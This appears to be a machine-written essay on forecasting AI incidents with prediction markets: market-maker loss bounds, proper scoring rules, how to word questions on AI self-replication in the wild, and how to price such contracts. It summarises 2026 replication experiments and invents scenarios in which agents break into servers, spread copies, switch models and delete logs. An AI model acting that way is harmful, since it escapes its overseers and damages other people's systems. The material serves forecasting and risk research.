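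The maximum loss follows from the cost function. Before anyone trades, both terms in the brackets equal 1, so C is b ln 2. Suppose traders then buy YES until it costs almost $1. The NO term becomes negligible and C is almost exactly q₁, so traders have paid a total of about q₁ − b ln 2. If the event happens, the market maker owes them q₁, so it loses b ln 2, or about 0.69b. The same reasoning applies to NO, so b ln 2 is the most the sponsor can lose, however many people trade.

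A larger b makes the price harder to move but raises the sponsor's possible loss. Moving the price from 10% to 20% costs a trader b ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.118b. A sponsor who wants that move to cost $1,000 needs a b of roughly 8,500 and could lose about $5,900. The sponsor's losses go to traders, mostly those who moved the price in the right direction, so Chen and Pennock treat the loss as the cost of gathering information. For a foundation that funds AI safety research, $5,900 would be a small amount to pay for several years of forecasts on replication.

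The sponsor can reduce her expected loss by opening the market at her own estimate. If she opens it at 5% and is right about the chance, she expects to lose at most 0.20b, compared with as much as 0.69b if she opens it at 50%. But her worst-case loss rises to b ln 20, or about 3b, which she loses if the unlikely event happens and traders see it coming.

Manifold's market maker can also lose no more than the mana in its pool. Chen and Pennock compare Hanson's rule with one based on logarithmic utility, which is mathematically the same as Manifold's basic formula for a yes-or-no question. For the same maximum loss, the price is harder to move near 50% under Hanson's rule and harder to move near 0% or 100% under the other. For example, if both markets open at 50% with a maximum loss of 100, later pushing the price from 2% to 4% costs about 3 under Hanson's rule and about 6 under Manifold's.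 Manifold's formula therefore has an advantage on questions about unlikely incidents.

### Scored forecasts

Metaculus forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%, which they can change at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a time-weighted median. Users can also run their own sets of questions, such as the community *Forecasting AI Futures*, which has 11 questions and one moderator.

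The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If that probability is p, the logarithmic score is ln p, which is zero for a perfect forecast and increasingly negative for worse ones. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, the site rescales this into a Baseline score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. For yes-or-no questions the formula is:

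Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

The table shows what a forecaster can expect if she believes that replication in the wild has a 10% chance and reports either that figure or a different one.

| Probability reported | Score if YES | Score if NO | Average score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −564 | +99 | +32 |
| 5% | −332 | +93 | +50 |
| 10% | −232 | +85 | +53 |
| 20% | −132 | +68 | +48 |

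She does best by reporting 10%. This holds for any belief. If she thinks the chance is q and reports r, her expected logarithmic score is

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r). It is positive when r is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when r is above q, so her expected score is highest when she reports exactly what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, but some plausible rules lack it. If Metaculus awarded forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome, she would expect 0.82 points for an honest 10% and 0.90 for claiming replication was impossible.

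Hanson's market maker uses the same logarithm. A trader who moves the price from r to s gains b ln(s/r) if the event happens, which is b times the difference between the logarithmic scores of the two forecasts. She therefore earns money if she improves on the previous forecast and loses money if she makes it worse.

The logarithmic score is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If replication happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores −897, while one who said 1% scores −564. Under the Brier score, a common alternative that uses squared errors, their penalties would be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.980. Metaculus cites this sensitivity as a reason to prefer logarithmic scores, since one of its aims is to forecast rare events with serious consequences.

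Metaculus averages scores over the whole period for which a question was scheduled to stay open. If an AI replicated in the wild halfway through that period, the question would resolve YES and every forecaster would score zero for the remaining half. Someone who had forecast 90% from the start would then get about 42 points instead of 85. The zeros stop forecasters from gaining by reporting nearly 100% at first and lowering it later, whatever they believe. Without them, this strategy would work because the question can resolve YES early but can resolve NO only at the end.

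A proper score does not reward choosing important questions or working hard on them. Astral Codex Ten reported this objection to Metaculus's old points system. Under that system, forecasters could gain points on many questions even if they were completely wrong, so the best way to collect points was to forecast on everything. Metaculus replaced those points as its main score in late 2023. Its newer Peer score compares each forecaster with the others and adds up to zero across them, so nobody gains just by taking part. But a forecaster can still get a decent score by copying the median, which is why many tournament questions hide it at first.

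### Private bets with judges

Two people who disagree can also bet directly, on terms they write themselves. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet between the market's creator, who took NO, and Geby Jaff, founder of Archivara, who took YES. Three judges chosen by agreement will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. Jaff wins if they decide that AI agents produced at least ten of the papers largely on their own, each from a single high-level goal. To decide, the judges ask whether fewer than ten short instructions could sum up everything the human contributed.

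No leaderboard measures this, and an exchange would probably find it too subjective to list. Expert judges can read each paper and decide. For replication, they could judge whether a security company's report shows one copy of a model making another, but they could not assess an outbreak that nobody had noticed.

A private bet also reveals little about probability. Each side risks $1,000, so the bet shows only that Jaff thought YES more likely than not and the creator thought the opposite. The linked Manifold market, which had 25 traders, stood at 11% in a copy from March 2026. At that probability, Jaff's side of the bet would lose $780 on average, and fair stakes would be $110 from Jaff against $890 from the creator.

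The arrangement depends heavily on trust. The loser agrees to pay, but the terms do not mention anyone holding the money. In March 2026, with the bet already under way, the page named only one of the three judges and listed the others as still to be decided. Bettors would do better to name every judge, and a substitute, before either side has a reason to object to them. The creator also trades in the linked market, but has promised to resolve it according to the judges' votes.

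### Whether real money predicts better

A bet prompted the best-known test of whether real money improves forecasts. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money market NewsFutures, challenged Justin Wolfers, an economist who favoured real money, to bet a bottle of wine on which kind of market was more accurate. Servan-Schreiber tells the story in an article carried by Jewish World Review in July 2026. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) then compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money exchange, on more than 200 American football games in the 2003–2004 season. The play-money market was as accurate as the real-money one.

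Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors suggest that two opposing forces may explain the result. Plausibly, real money motivates people to look for information, while play money gives skilled forecasters more influence, because traders can build up a large balance only by predicting well. On a real-money exchange, anyone with savings can place a large bet.

Football is probably a favourable test for play money, since fans follow the game anyway and most of the useful information is public. *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events outside sport. AI is closer to those events, since forecasters may have to read technical papers that few people read for fun.

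The exchange with the most money does not necessarily have the best prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 US election cycle. By their measure, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that then limited stakes to $850, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most trading. This measure covers only whether a price favored the correct outcome, not how strongly, and the results may also depend on which questions each exchange listed.

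*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored the probabilities themselves and found the opposite ranking, with Polymarket slightly more accurate than Kalshi in every state it examined. Both did better than poll-based models in those states. But Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days, were less accurate, which the paper attributes to low volume that left traders with little to gain. An AI incident contract on a large exchange would probably resemble the district markets more than the presidential one.

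In these studies, real money has a modest advantage when finding the answer takes work and enough people trade to make that work profitable. The studies provide less evidence about scored sites and mostly cover sport and elections, so the record on AI questions needs separate treatment.

For capability questions, a real-money exchange is usually the best choice if the result is a public score on a fixed date. Traders know how the contract will be settled, and their money is tied up for only weeks or months. The monthly contracts on the top-ranked model meet these conditions. If recognising a capability takes expert judgement, as with autonomous research, a private bet with judges is better, ideally with a parallel Manifold market to provide a price.

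Incident questions are better suited to Metaculus. A forecaster who thinks replication has a 2% chance can say so without finding someone to bet against or tying up money until 2030. The median's accuracy depends on who forecasts, though, and many forecasters will not update often. A Manifold market with a well-funded pool is a useful addition because it rewards whoever reacts first to news. Manifold also lends users mana against their existing bets, so they can keep betting while they wait for a long-running question to resolve. A real-money contract would give people more reason to investigate, but it would probably need a sponsor to keep it active, and someone could profit from it by causing the incident.

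None of these forms works for the most extreme incidents. If AI killed everyone, nobody could collect on YES, so traders have no financial reason to buy it at any price. Kendiukhov's post *AI Doom Markets* lists several such questions on Manifold, which a commenter there calls "mana-weighted polls". Bets on replication in the wild don't have this problem, because winners could still collect after most outbreaks.

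## Writing the question

Two forecasters who agree about what AI will do can give very different probabilities if they read a question differently. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, found an example in a Forecasting Research Institute study of why people disagree about AI risk. One criterion was that AI systems could resist shutdown "in the wild". Pfau could not tell whether this meant paying for spare copies at several cloud companies or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which he thought would be much harder for the largest models. He estimated that the ambiguity could explain up to a tenfold difference in forecasts.

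Pfau also guessed, around 2024, that a third of AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold were ambiguous enough to change his probability by more than 10%. He put the share of contentious markets on Polymarket below 5%. These are one user's impressions. Some of the faults he describes are easy to fix, such as benchmark questions that do not say whether a model may search the web. He thought it would be quite easy to halve the share of ambiguous AI questions and hard to get it down to 5%.

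### The AI Warning Signs rules

The AI Warning Signs question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, probably has the most careful wording for replication so far. Manifold's copy gives the full rules. The answer is YES if, according to credible sources, an AI system built on a large language model or similar general-purpose model replicates itself onto at least 50 devices before January 1, 2030. The rules also include four pieces of fine print.

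The threshold of 50 devices stops a small accident or demonstration from settling the question, but it is unclear what counts toward it. Zhou and Freeman needed 15 television boxes to run one model, so 50 infected boxes might hold only three complete copies. At that ratio, a network of two million such devices, the size Kimwolf reached, would run about 133,000 copies, according to 华尔街见闻. It is also unclear from the rules whether all 50 devices must carry the system at the same time, which matters if owners keep removing it. Nor is it clear whether 50 virtual machines on one physical server count as 50 devices.

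The system must spread without continued human control. This excludes a hacker who uses AI to install copies one at a time. A victim may click on a link, and the system may send stolen data back to its maker, but the system does not count if, after its release, it needed a deliberate signal from an operator to keep replicating. Software updates are a hard case. Suppose a criminal releases a worm that stalls after 30 devices, then fixes a bug remotely, and the worm spreads to 10,000 more without her. The wording suggests a NO resolution, although the second phase is the kind of spread the question is about.

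The question counts both deliberate and accidental releases, so it can be resolved without knowing the motives of a person who may never be found. But this means the price is not an estimate of the chance that a model escapes by itself.

At least one copy must have run and made another copy. This rules out a system that sends its weights to 50 machines where they sit unused. However, one working copy is enough, so the other 49 could be unused files. Somebody would also have to establish which device infected which, and that could be difficult if the worm deleted its logs.

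Finally, at least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest, so that the worm has to spread on the open internet and not just inside one company. In the example, a company owns 41 of 50 infected devices, and the answer is NO until the worm reaches one more device outside the company. This cut-off can give odd results. A worm on 40 computers at a company and ten at its supplier would count, but one on 5,000 computers in one hospital group and nine elsewhere would not.

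### What "itself" covers

None of the fine print defines "itself". The simplest case is an exact copy of the weights. An agent can send the weights from its own machine or, as Air and colleagues found in some of Palisade's runs, download them from the public site Hugging Face. The new machine ends up with the same file either way, so it would be strange to count only one method.

A model could also change as it copies itself, for example by compressing its weights to fit a smaller device or training the copy further for a new task. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme case, a tiny model with 10,761 weights. The model writes a program that builds a new network, loads the parent's weights into it, alters them slightly and saves the result. The offspring's weights are never identical to the parent's, but they are clearly inherited. A rule that required identical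 files would exclude all of these offspring, along with any ordinary worm that compressed its model.

Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing lab Irregular observed agents switching to different models unprompted. If a worm did this halfway through an outbreak, every device might have the same software but the models could be unrelated.

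Closed models cause the largest disagreement, because an agent running on one can spread without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that sends its queries to a language model hosted elsewhere. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another. To replicate, an agent has to copy its files to a rented server and start the program there, which the post describes as well within the ability of current models. Each copy still depends on somebody else's model, but it can switch to another provider if one cuts it off.

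Under the AI Warning Signs rules, 50 such agents could plausibly count. The rules refer to an "AI system", which can mean the agent as a whole, and they mention weights only in an example about unused copies. The post predicts that this kind of spread will come sooner than the spread of models themselves and do less harm. A forecaster who counts it should therefore give a higher probability than one who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else.

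A trader raised the same problem on an older question, Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* The trader wrote that if a virus only queries a model in the cloud, "the virus replicates but the LM does not". The creator seems to have taken this as a question about stealing a company's weights, and replied that such a theft would not qualify.

### Sources and the deadline

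The rules do not specify which sources are credible. Even credible people who agree about the facts can disagree about what counts as self-replication. Zhou and Freeman wrote that GLM-5.2 was capable of "end to end replication" in their simplified tests, while Kurtzer wrote, according to The Dispute Index, that the experiments showed no self-replication at all. If the same disagreement followed a real outbreak, whoever resolved the question would have to choose a side.

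The deadline applies to the event, but the rules set no deadline for the evidence. If an outbreak began in November 2029 and a security company proved it in March 2030, the literal answer would be YES. But somebody who checked the news on January 1, 2030 would have answered NO, and the rules do not specify whether to wait for later evidence.

### The 2026 experiments under these rules

The table applies the rules to the 2026 tests, using their reported results.

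| Test | Did the model copy itself? | 50 devices? | No continued human control? | Did a copy make a copy? | Ten devices with another owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade: Claude Opus 4.6 | No, it installed Qwen | No, 1 | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Palisade: Qwen across four countries | Yes | No, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Toronto worm | Partly, as most machines got only its software | No, about 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
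| Anthropic: simulated devices | No, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model | No, 8 | Yes | Doubtful, as GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server | No |
| Anthropic: television boxes | No | No, 15 | No, researchers installed the model | No | No |

Every test fails the conditions on the number of devices and on ownership. Palisade's Qwen chain meets all the others, and both of its failures are partly due to money. At $1 to $2 an hour for a suitable chip, 50 machines would cost $1,200 to $2,400 a day.

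The ownership clause might not stop such an experiment from counting. Air and colleagues rented their four machines from three companies. If the cloud company counts as the owner, a research group could rent 40 machines from one company and ten from another, run a longer chain and meet every condition without any victims. If the customer counts as the owner, the same experiment would not count. The words "like a computer virus" in the title suggest that the author had unwilling victims in mind, but the rules don't require any.

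### How other wordings differ

Suppose a criminal releases a worm that runs an open-weight model. It copies itself to thousands of strangers' computers without further help and does $200 million of damage. The AI Warning Signs question would resolve YES. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers damage of more than $100 million in 2026, would probably resolve NO even if all this happened that year, because its rules exclude human misuse and systems that operate as designed. But the rules also define loss of control to include AI that "behaves autonomously in harmful ways", which describes the worm.

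According to the page, an AI wrote that description. It counts economic harm from market disruptions as damage, and its background section mentions a chatbot's false answer that wiped $100 billion off share prices. If falls in share prices count, that answer alone did a thousand times the damage required. A bettor who bought YES because she feared an escaped model could then win because of a chatbot's mistake. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which also covers incidents with 100 deaths, avoids this problem because it generally excludes stock-market swings.

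The questions also have different rules on human instructions. On the $1 billion question, an incident counts if a person tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the AI only helps with research. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, taken from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, excludes any break-in that a person directly asked for, but a general instruction such as "improve our security" does not rule one out.

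The MIT question has the strictest evidence standard. A government body, an international organisation or a major news outlet reporting their findings must describe the event and call it a serious breach or something equivalent. This takes much of the decision away from the market's creator. It also excludes any event that a company discloses but no official body comments on.

Real events can be hard to classify even under these rules. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The MIT question excludes tests on simulated systems, but these systems were real. It also requires a deployed AI rather than a laboratory demonstration, and this was a test that had reached the outside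 world by mistake. Even if the systems were sensitive enough to qualify, the question's creator would have to use the final rule, which calls for a good-faith judgment that leans against counting ambiguous cases.

The table compares the rules that would matter most after an AI worm. The second column assumes that a criminal released it on purpose.

| Question | Can the worm count? | Evidence required | If proof arrives late | Who decides borderline cases |
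|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Warning Signs | Yes | Unnamed credible sources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Manifold: first replication | Yes | Whatever the creator finds compelling | Counts for the year the proof appears | The creator |
| Manifold: $100 million | Probably not | Incident databases, official filings, court papers or major news | NO under the rules | Not stated |
| Manifold: restricted systems | Not if the criminal told it to break in | An official body's findings | NO | The creator or moderators |
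| Manifold: $1 billion | Yes, if the AI did the planning | Not stated | Not stated | The creator |

On the $100 million question, a trader asked whether incidents from earlier in 2026 would count if somebody uncovered one later. The reply was that any incident in 2026 counts. But the rules require public documentation by December 31, 2026, so an incident from November 2026 that became public in January 2027 would count according to the reply but not under the rules.

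### Strict rules and lenient judges

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* shows how hard it is to choose a standard of proof. Two of its options, one on serious incidents and one on cybersecurity incidents, required a direct link to "misaligned agent behavior". The creator promised to apply this strictly, requiring somebody to demonstrate unambiguously that the AI acted maliciously and intentionally, in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developer intended. A trader, William Gunn, objected that no incident would ever meet a standard of "directly and unambiguously", and that the result would "say more about the resolver than the question".

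The creator replied that the rules were deliberately strict, to avoid resolving on speculation or rumours. Gunn then asked whether evidence that would convince most people was enough, or whether an investigator would have to swear that AI was responsible and that the incident could not have happened without it. He suggested starting the question with "Will I believe that", or relying on a public database of AI incidents. The creator answered that official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would generally be enough, even without proof that the incident required AI.

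That answer would matter a lot for a worm. The $1 billion question does require that the incident would not have happened without AI. If an AI worm got in through flaws that an ordinary worm could also have used, it would be easy to show that AI was directly involved, but it might be impossible to show that the damage depended on AI.

Gunn's objection was reasonable, at least for the options on misaligned agents, because investigators can often recover what an AI system did but rarely what it intended. Yet while the market was open, the option on a serious incident caused by a misaligned agent stood at 47%. Its 27 traders may have expected clear proof, or they may have expected the creator to be more lenient than promised, but we cannot tell which from the price.

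Both kinds of rule distort a price. Suppose the true chance of an AI outbreak before 2030 is 10%. If strict rules would recognise only four outbreaks in ten, the contract is worth 4 cents. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a lesser event without an outbreak, such as an agent spreading only its text files. Under loose rules, a lenient judge would accept every outbreak and half of the lesser events, so the contract is worth 20 cents, half of which depends on how the judge sees the lesser event.

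The price of a market with strict rules is usually easier to correct. A reader who thinks the rules would miss six outbreaks in ten can multiply the price by two and a half. To correct the price under loose rules, she would have to predict one person's opinion, possibly before that person has formed it. So a writer should generally prefer strict rules about things that investigators can count or trace, and avoid requirements about intention.

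### A model question

The wording below is for the first replication in the wild. Some of its numbers are arbitrary, but a trader can know them in advance.

*Will an AI model spread by copying itself across other people's devices before January 1, 2030?*

1. The answer is YES if an AI model spreads to at least 50 devices, belonging to at least ten users, without those users' agreement. A company counts as one user. Whoever rents a server is its user, and each virtual machine is one device. Devices still count after somebody removes the model.
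2. At least ten complete, working copies of the model must have run on those devices. The weights may be compressed or altered, but they must come from the original's weights, whether by direct copying or by download. Several devices that run one model together hold one copy. A device that only sends queries to a copy on another infected device counts towards the 50. A device that sends its queries to a company's hosted model does not.
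3. At least one copy must have made a working copy that then made another.
4. A person may release the model, or it may escape. After that, nobody may choose its targets, break into devices for it or install its copies. If somebody updates the worm, its later spread is a new release, and at least one release must meet rules 1 to 3 without the others.
5. The arbiter must find it more likely than not that the event met each condition. The finding must rest on a published technical report by people who examined infected devices or their logs. The report may estimate totals from a sample.
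6. If reports conflict, the arbiter follows this order: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the UK's National Cyber Security Centre; Mandiant, Microsoft or another security company that investigated the incident; then the model's developer or a cloud company, if outside investigators saw its logs. News stories are not evidence, but they may lead to it.
7. Reports published by June 30, 2030 count if they concern events before the deadline. If a body named in rule 6 is still investigating then, the limit moves to December 31, 2030. Trading continues until resolution.
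8. If the event met rules 1 and 2 but the evidence leaves the arbiter unable to say either way on rule 3 or rule 4, the question resolves at 50%. If both remain unclear, or if a number falls short, it resolves NO.
9. The arbiter is METR, an AI evaluation group. If METR declines, or has worked for the model's developer on the incident, the UK AI Security Institute decides. The arbiter publishes its reasons.

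Neither organisation has agreed to do this, and a government institute might refuse to judge a bet. The writer would need their consent, or a different arbiter, before opening the question.

METR is a natural choice of arbiter because it has recently done such work. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. Rules 3 and 4 would be very hard to apply from press releases alone. But the agreement creates a conflict of interest if the model belongs to Anthropic, so the question needs a substitute arbiter. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. Rule 7 allows six months because an eight-week investigation into a mid-December outbreak would end well after the deadline.

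Rule 2 excludes agents that depend on a company's hosted model. Zhou and Freeman worry about replicators with no central point to shut off. A hosted model has such a point, even if the agent can look for another provider. Agents that copy only their text files deserve a separate question.

The 50% rule is a compromise. On the $1 billion question, the creator planned to void borderline cases. A trader objected that this would take back the profits of people who had already sold at a better price, and suggested resolving to a percentage instead. The creator was willing to consider 50% but thought finer gradations too subjective. When an event is unlikely, though, resolving at 50% favors YES holders. Someone who bought YES at 10 cents would gain 40 cents, and someone who bought NO at 90 cents would lose 40. Rule 8 therefore applies only after the arbiter has found a large outbreak with at least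 ten working copies.

### Two invented incidents

In November 2029, a criminal releases a worm that runs a compressed open-weight model on television boxes. Each copy of the model runs across 16 boxes. By December 10, the worm has spread to 208 boxes in 150 homes without help. The criminal then sends an update, and the worm reaches thousands more. In April 2030, a security company publishes a report on a sample of the boxes, using their logs to trace the spread from one copy to a second and then a third, all before the update.

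The model question resolves YES. The 208 boxes held 13 complete copies, rule 4 treats the spread before the update as a separate release, and rule 7 allows the April report. Under the AI Warning Signs rules, traders could argue about whether the worm relied on the update, and the question might already have resolved NO in January.

In the other incident, set in June 2029, a user tells an agent running on a closed model to keep a web service online whatever happens. The agent breaks into 300 servers at 40 companies and copies its text files and software to them. Each new agent queries the developer's hosted model. Newspapers call the original agent the first self-replicating AI. It may well count as one under the AI Warning Signs rules, but the model question would resolve NO because no weights have moved and the developer can cut off every agent.

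The developer closes the account in July. The agents switch to an open-weight model, which soon runs on 12 of the servers. The other 288 send their queries to those 12. The outbreak now meets rules 1 and 2, and nobody has helped it since the first instruction. But the agents have deleted their logs. The 12 copies may have made one another, or a single agent may have installed them all from the same downloaded file. If the arbiter cannot tell which happened, the question resolves at 50%.

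## Pricing an AI incident

A forecaster who thinks an AI model will probably replicate in the wild some day has to adjust that probability before she can price a contract on it. The contract has a deadline, somebody has to prove the event happened, the exchange may hold her money for years, and after the worst incidents she could not collect at all. Anyone who wants to infer beliefs from a price has to reverse these adjustments.

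### From a deadline to a yearly rate

The simplest way to compare questions with different deadlines is to assume that an event which hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any month. Call the yearly rate h, and divide the T years before the deadline into n short periods. The chance of getting through one period without the event is about 1 − hT/n. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−hT) as the periods get shorter. So

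P(event by T) = 1 − e^(−hT)

and, solving for the rate,

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

In January 2025, Manifold's copy of the AI Warning Signs question stood at 82%, with five years left before its deadline of January 1, 2030. That implies a constant rate of −ln(0.18)/5, or about 0.34 a year, which gives a 29% chance of an outbreak in each year that begins without one. At that rate, the chance of an outbreak by the start of December 2026 was 48%.

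Nobody had publicly confirmed an outbreak by the end of October 2026. The odds of one by then were nearly even, so its absence is weak evidence that 82% was too high. The price should have fallen anyway, because less time remained. If 2026 ends without an outbreak, the same rate gives 64% for the remaining three years. Even the three months from January to April 2025 should have taken about two points off the price, but Manifold's thinly traded price did not move.

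A constant rate is a poor model here because it treats the AI systems of 2025 and 2029 as equally likely to spread. Success rates in Palisade's test rose steeply from one Claude model to the next. Better defences could offset some of this, and an outbreak may also depend on a criminal choosing to release such a system, but a rising rate is more plausible than a constant one. When the rate changes, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−H), where H is the rate summed over the whole period.

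The forecaster may also be unsure of the rate, in which case she can learn about it from a year without an incident, which also leaves less time for one to occur. The table compares three models that all give a probability of about 82% for the full five years. In the second, she thinks rates of 1.0 and 0.2 a year are equally likely. In the third, the rate starts near 0.04 a year and doubles every year.

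| | Constant rate | Either 1.0 or 0.2 | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2025 | 29% | 41% | 5% |
| By the end of 2026 | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| By the end of 2027 | 64% | 70% | 32% |
| By the end of 2028 | 75% | 77% | 56% |
| By the end of 2029 | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| New price if nothing happens by the end of 2026 | 64% | 54% | 79% |

Three forecasters who agreed in January 2025 could therefore disagree by 25 points two years later without any of them making a mistake. A reader can tell which model traders have in mind from prices for several deadlines, but not from a single price for 2030.

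Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) has a date as its answer, not a yes or no. In February 2025, its forecasters gave a 25% chance by December 2025, 50% by November 2026 and 75% by October 2027. At a constant rate, the chance would take as long to rise from 50% to 75% as from zero to 50%, because each step halves the chance that the event hasn't happened yet. The forecasters put the first step at 21 months and the second at 11, so they expected the rate to rise. However, there were only two forecasters, and they were predicting a capability, which should arrive before an outbreak.

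A set of yes-or-no contracts with successive deadlines gives the same information, provided that traders keep the prices consistent. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* covers when OpenAI will report that a model has reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework. In December 2025, the price was 43% for a deadline in the second half of 2027, 46% for one in the first half of 2028 and 59% for one in the second half of 2028. Dividing each rise by the chance that the event hadn't happened by the previous deadline gives 3/57, or 5%, for the first interval and 13/54, or 24%, for the second. There is no obvious reason for such a jump in the middle of 2028. The market had three traders, who had probably never compared the prices for different deadlines.

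### Allowing for proof

The rate gives the chance that an event happens, but the contract pays only if somebody proves it. Let d be the chance that investigators find a real event, attribute it to an AI model and report it in time. Let f be the chance that the question resolves YES by mistake when there was no such event. Then

P(YES) = P(event) × d + (1 − P(event)) × f

A forecaster can estimate d in stages. If she thinks somebody would notice an outbreak 85% of the time, recognise an AI model as the cause in 80% of those cases, and publish before the deadline in 90% of the cases where the cause is recognised, d is about 0.6. If she also puts the chance of an outbreak at 50% and f at 5%, the fair price is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 32.5 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance of an outbreak would underestimate it by 17.5 points.

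Rearranging the formula gives the belief behind a price:

P(event) = (price − f) / (d − f)

With the same values of d and f, a price of 32.5 cents implies a 50% chance of an outbreak. A price of 60 cents implies certainty, and no belief about outbreaks could justify a higher price. So the traders who priced the AI Warning Signs question at 82% must have thought detection much more likely than d assumes, expected a lenient resolution, or not considered the matter. If d is 0.9 instead, a price of 82% implies a 91% chance of an outbreak.

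Mistakes in resolving a contract matter most when the event is unlikely. If the chance of an outbreak is 2%, the fair price is 6.1 cents, of which 4.9 cents come from the chance that the contract wrongly resolves YES. Doubling the chance of an outbreak to 4% adds only about a cent. The price of a contract on a very unlikely incident can therefore reflect how traders expect the question to be resolved more than how likely they think the incident is.

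The resolution is also imperfect evidence of whether an outbreak happened. In the first example, a YES would mean a 92% chance that one had happened, while a NO would still leave a 30% chance that one had happened but not been proved. So even if most such questions resolve NO, that would not by itself show that forecasters were too worried.

Delays in proving an outbreak also lower the price. If proof always takes six months and must arrive by the deadline, only outbreaks in the first four and a half years count. Under the constant rate, this lowers the price from 82% to 79%. If the rate doubles every year, the price falls to 70%, because much of the danger comes in the last six months.

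### Money that the exchange holds for years

A dollar that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar now, because a trader could invest today's dollar in the meantime. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in three years is worth $1/1.04³ today, or about 89 cents. She should pay no more than that for a contract she is certain will pay $1 then.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 as an example. For months, NO cost about 96 cents, which would mean a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read as a probability. But a buyer certain of NO would earn only about 4.2% for locking up her money for most of the year, so 96 cents could have been a reasonable price even for a certain outcome.

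Gebele and Matthes tried to measure this discount across Polymarket. They looked at markets that ran for at least two weeks and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven consecutive days. For each length of time left before settlement, they took the most expensive of these contracts, assumed that traders had almost no doubt about them, and calculated the yearly return that the price offered. The average return was between 3% and 7%, depending on the cutoff they used for the most expensive contracts. Before any correction, contracts priced at 90 cents or more were about 1.7 cents further below their eventual payout for every extra 100 days they had to run. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern.

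The upper figure is probably too high. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that some real doubt may remain in these prices, which would make the discount look larger than it is. They also left out markets where a near-certain price later collapsed, though traders could not have identified those markets in advance. Even at the lower figure, delay explains nearly half of the pattern.

Discounting does not simply lower every price, because traders on both sides have to put up money. Let D be today's value of $1 at settlement, and Q the chance that a trader gives to a YES resolution. She will pay up to D × Q for YES and up to D × (1 − Q) for NO. Since buying NO amounts to selling YES, she has no reason to trade while the price of YES is between

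D × Q and 1 − D × (1 − Q)

With three years to go, D is 0.889. If she thinks the chance is 2%, the range runs from 1.8 cents to 12.9 cents. An enthusiast's bid of 10 cents could stand for months even if every careful trader thought the contract was worth 2, because anyone betting against it would have to lock up 90 cents to win 10. The range extends much further above her estimate than below it, so long-dated contracts on unlikely events tend to be too expensive. The reverse is true for near-certain events, whose prices tend to be too low.

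Antweiler (2012) explains the same bias by the different returns from buying YES and NO. If a contract worth 20 cents costs 18, buying YES earns 11%. If it costs 22, buying NO at 78 cents earns less than 3%. Traders with other uses for their money will correct the first mistake long before the second. Page and Clemen (2013) found this kind of bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. More than 100 days before a market ended, prices near 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points.

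Interest on open positions should reduce the problem, and both large exchanges now offer it. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250, counting both cash and positions. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere then gives up only half a percentage point a year. For a trader who puts the probability at 2%, the range shrinks to between about 2 and 3.5 cents, so she would sell to the enthusiast at 10 cents. Interest mainly helps the NO side of unlikely events, where most of the money is. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time, so traders can't count on it until 2030.

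Polymarket pays 4%, but only in markets it selects. A list from before the 2026 midterms had 13 events, all about elections, a war or the fate of political leaders. Polymarket would not pay the 4% on an AI question unless it added the question to its list.

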